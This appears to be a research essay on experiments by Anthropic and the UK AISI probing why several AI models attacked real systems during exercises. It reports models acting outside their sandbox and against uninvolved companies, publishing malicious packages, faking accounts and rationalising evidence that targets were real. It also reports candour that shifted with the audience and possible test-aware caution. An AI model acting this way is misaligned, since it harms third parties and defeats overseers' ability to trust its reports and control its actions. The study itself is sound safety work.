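The agent's belief is p, the probability it assigns to the system being real, and its aims are described by b/c, the importance of the task relative to the harm. An agent that counts the harm as five times as important as the task has a ratio of 0.2, so it attacks if it puts p at 0.05. An agent that counts the harm as half as important as the task has a ratio of 2, so it attacks even if it is certain that the system is real. The attack shows only that p is below b/c. Belief and aims are therefore confounded, meaning that the data cannot separate their effects, much as parameters and discrepancy are confounded in a simulator.

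An experiment can partly separate a mistaken belief from a motive to hold it by changing p while holding b and c fixed. If new evidence raises p to 0.9 for both agents, the first stops and the second carries on. Anthropic's researchers ran experiments of this kind by cutting an incident's transcript at a chosen point, editing what the model had just seen, and having the model continue from there many times.

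Biased reasoning complicates the result because an agent with a ratio of 0.2 might explain the new evidence away, keep p at 0.05 and carry on. It would have stopped if it had read the evidence properly. Researchers therefore have to check whether the edit changed the belief as well as the behaviour. They can question the model or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but both checks rely on the model's own statements.

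### Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each output from the incident without the preceding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its chain of thought during the incident, the model had treated only 1 per cent as evidence of a real system and 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and had ignored the question for the other 27 per cent.

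Some of this gap would appear even without bias, because the fresh copies had not seen the statement that there was no internet access. Suppose this statement makes a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each output is twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output, a fresh copy that started with even odds should put the chance that the internet is real at two thirds, while the model in the incident should still favour a simulation by 500 to 1. After ten outputs, the model should consider the two about equally likely, and after twenty it should favour the real internet by about 1,000 to 1.

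That calculation gives the outputs too much weight because it treats them as independent evidence. A good enough replica of the internet would produce all of them. Mythos 5 could have tested for a replica, but it never did so systematically in a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether they might. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. Evidence that the systems were real accumulated throughout, so a belief that they were not real should have weakened if it was based on the evidence.

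The answers also depended on the audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers and in 27 per cent when researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming complete certainty in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it gave a 5 per cent chance that its target was real. Asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. The question made the higher figure awkward for its plan but gave it no new information about the target.

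To test behaviour directly, researchers edited the transcripts just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs of a real system such as genuine certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went on to act outside its sandbox, the sealed-off area meant for the exercise, in about 45 per cent of reruns.

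Such a large change in the stated belief should have reduced the attack if a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving it. But a model can write that a target "might be real" at almost any probability. If an edit raised p from 0.01 to 0.1, an agent with a ratio of 0.2 would acknowledge that the target might be real and continue the attack.

In a blunter edit, researchers added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it. It therefore gave real harm some weight, because an agent indifferent to harm would have had no reason to change course. But it seems to have needed near certainty that the host was real before it would stop, which is a fault in its aims whatever it believed.

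The position of a warning also mattered. Anthropic inserted a user message restricting the model to the systems named in its task. The model stopped in none of the reruns without the message, in 90 per cent when the message came immediately before its next action, and in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. The instruction was the same in both positions, so the difference is hard to explain by a fixed belief or a fixed weighting of harm. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already started, and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

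Readings of the network's internal activations were the weakest evidence. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a written description. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. The tool can invent content, so the significance of those 44 depends on how often it produces such descriptions by mistake. Its descriptions also showed signs of rationalisation in 4 per cent of the answers in which the model called its actions harmless. Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument for a simulation at the time, so the tool may have been describing only that text. The company considers these results inconclusive by themselves.

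### The research model tested reality and misread the result

Partway through the exercise, the internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and wrote about 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning on whether what it saw was real. The evidence was mixed. For example, one certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but a reply arrived faster than the model thought possible over a real connection. The model decided that it was inside a complete replica of the internet.

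Fresh copies of the model judged 66 per cent of this evidence to point to a real system. The original had read 31 per cent of it that way, 38 per cent as signs of a simulation and most of the rest as ambiguous. In 75 per cent of replays the model again decided that it was in a simulation, so the conclusion was not a chance result. When researchers suggested that its reading had been biased, the model was more candid than Mythos 5. It conceded the point at least partly every time, and in 28 per cent of answers it also changed its mind and called the environment real.

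The unprompted stop that had encouraged Anthropic in July turned out to be unusual. Researchers reran the transcript from the moment when the model recognised a real company's name, and it backed away within ten actions in 5.5 per cent of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43 per cent of the time. If the chances are not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

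Replacing the company's name with a fictitious one cut the rate from 5.5 per cent to zero. Researchers also wrote the first words of the model's next piece of reasoning for it:

| Opening supplied by the researchers | Reruns in which the model backed away |
|---|---|
| The environment is real | 100% |
| Neutral wording | 14% |
| The environment is simulated | 0% |

This is the closest Anthropic came to setting p directly, and the behaviour changed completely with it. This suggests that the research model's aims were acceptable once it accepted that a target was real, and that the fault lay in how it formed its belief. However, a supplied sentence may also steer a model because the model tends to continue in the same vein, so supplying one does not isolate the effect of belief.

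Another experiment changed b instead. The revised instructions let the model end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible to complete. When the model started from the point where its target had disappeared, it used this option every time within four turns. When it started from its deliberation about the internet, it did so 40 per cent of the time within ten turns. So the pressure to finish had contributed to the attack along with the wrong information.

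Hypothetical questions show how the belief and the pressure worked together. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not take its next step if it were certain that the target was real. It carried on anyway in 210 of those 225 cases, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plans. The activation readings showed a stable sign of rationalisation in only 10 of the 210.

### Opus 4.7 knew the company was real

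Opus 4.7 failed to find the hidden information on its intended target and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It correctly wrote that the website and its users were real, but wrongly assumed that it had permission. When questioned, it called the company real 89 per cent of the time and said that it was authorised to access the system 75 per cent of the time. It never gave much thought to the possibility that it was wrong, and it raised ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

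The edited transcripts distinguish between the two beliefs:

| Edit to the transcript | Reruns with any action against the company | Reruns that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Note from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, since the model already accepted that it was. The note is weaker evidence than the notice because it was an order, which a model can obey without changing any belief. The notice came from the company's own system and contained information about the model's situation.

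A false belief still does not fully explain the model's behaviour. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 what kind of system it was dealing with, it gave an average probability of 25 per cent that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. An agent is reckless if it attacks when, by its own estimate, it has a one in four chance of harming an uninvolved company. When researchers asked who had granted permission, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had none, and it could have asked itself that question before it began.

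Anthropic has studied the early version of Opus 4.6 less closely. This model made its target unreachable by mistake and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times. It never described its surroundings as simulated, and it treated the outside machines as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning. Only 1 per cent of its reasoning raised the possibility that they had an unrelated owner. Anthropic considers this incident the least worrying of the four because the model repeatedly tried to stop.

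### Edited evidence from a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran similar experiments after an incident of its own, which it reported in August 2026. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model had tried to get the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

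After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Anthropic's single line about a live host had worked much better, perhaps because it appeared in the latest output instead of a summary. Reminders about scope similarly became less effective with distance.

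Six of the seven models compared, including two of OpenAI's, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on how researchers measure belief. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's reasoning. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it should not change the odds that the maintainer is an AI. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of them supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions, so this pattern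 is good evidence of bias.

### Replications in simulated settings

Four incidents are too few to measure how common the behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did something like faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. The table shows the results alongside reruns of two real transcripts, each restarted just before a harmful step and continued for one turn.

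| Model | Severe harm in simulated exercises | Held back in Mythos 5's transcript | Held back in research model's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | about 23% | about 38% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 100% | near 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | about 85% | about 75% |

The two later models did better in the simulated exercises, but Opus 5 almost never held back in the research model's transcript. A single turn that follows another model's actions is weak evidence of what a model would do on a long task of its own. The simulated exercises allow long runs, but an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in them, so the rates of bad behaviour are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

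A more basic limit is that the exercises were simulations. In every harmful run, the model had written that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake, and it was right. The runs therefore show what models are willing to do once they believe they are in a simulation, but not how often they mistake reality for one. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because models sometimes conclude that real systems are simulated.

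Good behaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason. A model may hold back because it cares about harm or because it suspects it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. Anthropic suggests that better training may explain the improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 5.5, which did not attack, showed more awareness of being tested for alignment.

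In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a related criticism, that Anthropic's report on the later Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of whether awareness of a test made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Internal readings linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5.

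### A motive or a habit from training

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four incidents with wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. It does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked from that report alone. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's own account.

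The bias could also have arisen without a motive. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. Mythos 5 would then have had an ordinary discrepancy in its model of the world, having learned that apparent websites are usually mock-ups, which was true in training but false on the internet. This could explain why it dismissed so many signs so quickly, but not why it lowered its estimate when challenged about its plan or admitted more in private notes. An agent that collects only evidence its model predicts well can hold a self-confirming belief without any bias, but Mythos 5 had seen contrary evidence.

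A training experiment gives some further support to the explanation that a motive is involved. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of alignment tasks. Some tasks of this type are impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the model averaged about 5.2 before the extra tasks and 2.8 after them. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. If learning to accept failure makes a model read evidence more fairly, the wish to succeed was probably distorting its reading before. But the extra tasks might have improved its reading of evidence in some other way.

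A better test would keep the evidence the same and change which conclusion is convenient. Researchers could replay the research model's deliberation about the internet twice, once with a penalty-free way to end the task and once without, and count how many of the same outputs the model treats as signs of a real system. The counts should be about the same if its interpretation is a habit from training, but higher with the penalty-free exit if it has a motive to continue. Anthropic has already run the version with the exit, but it reports only how often the model quit.
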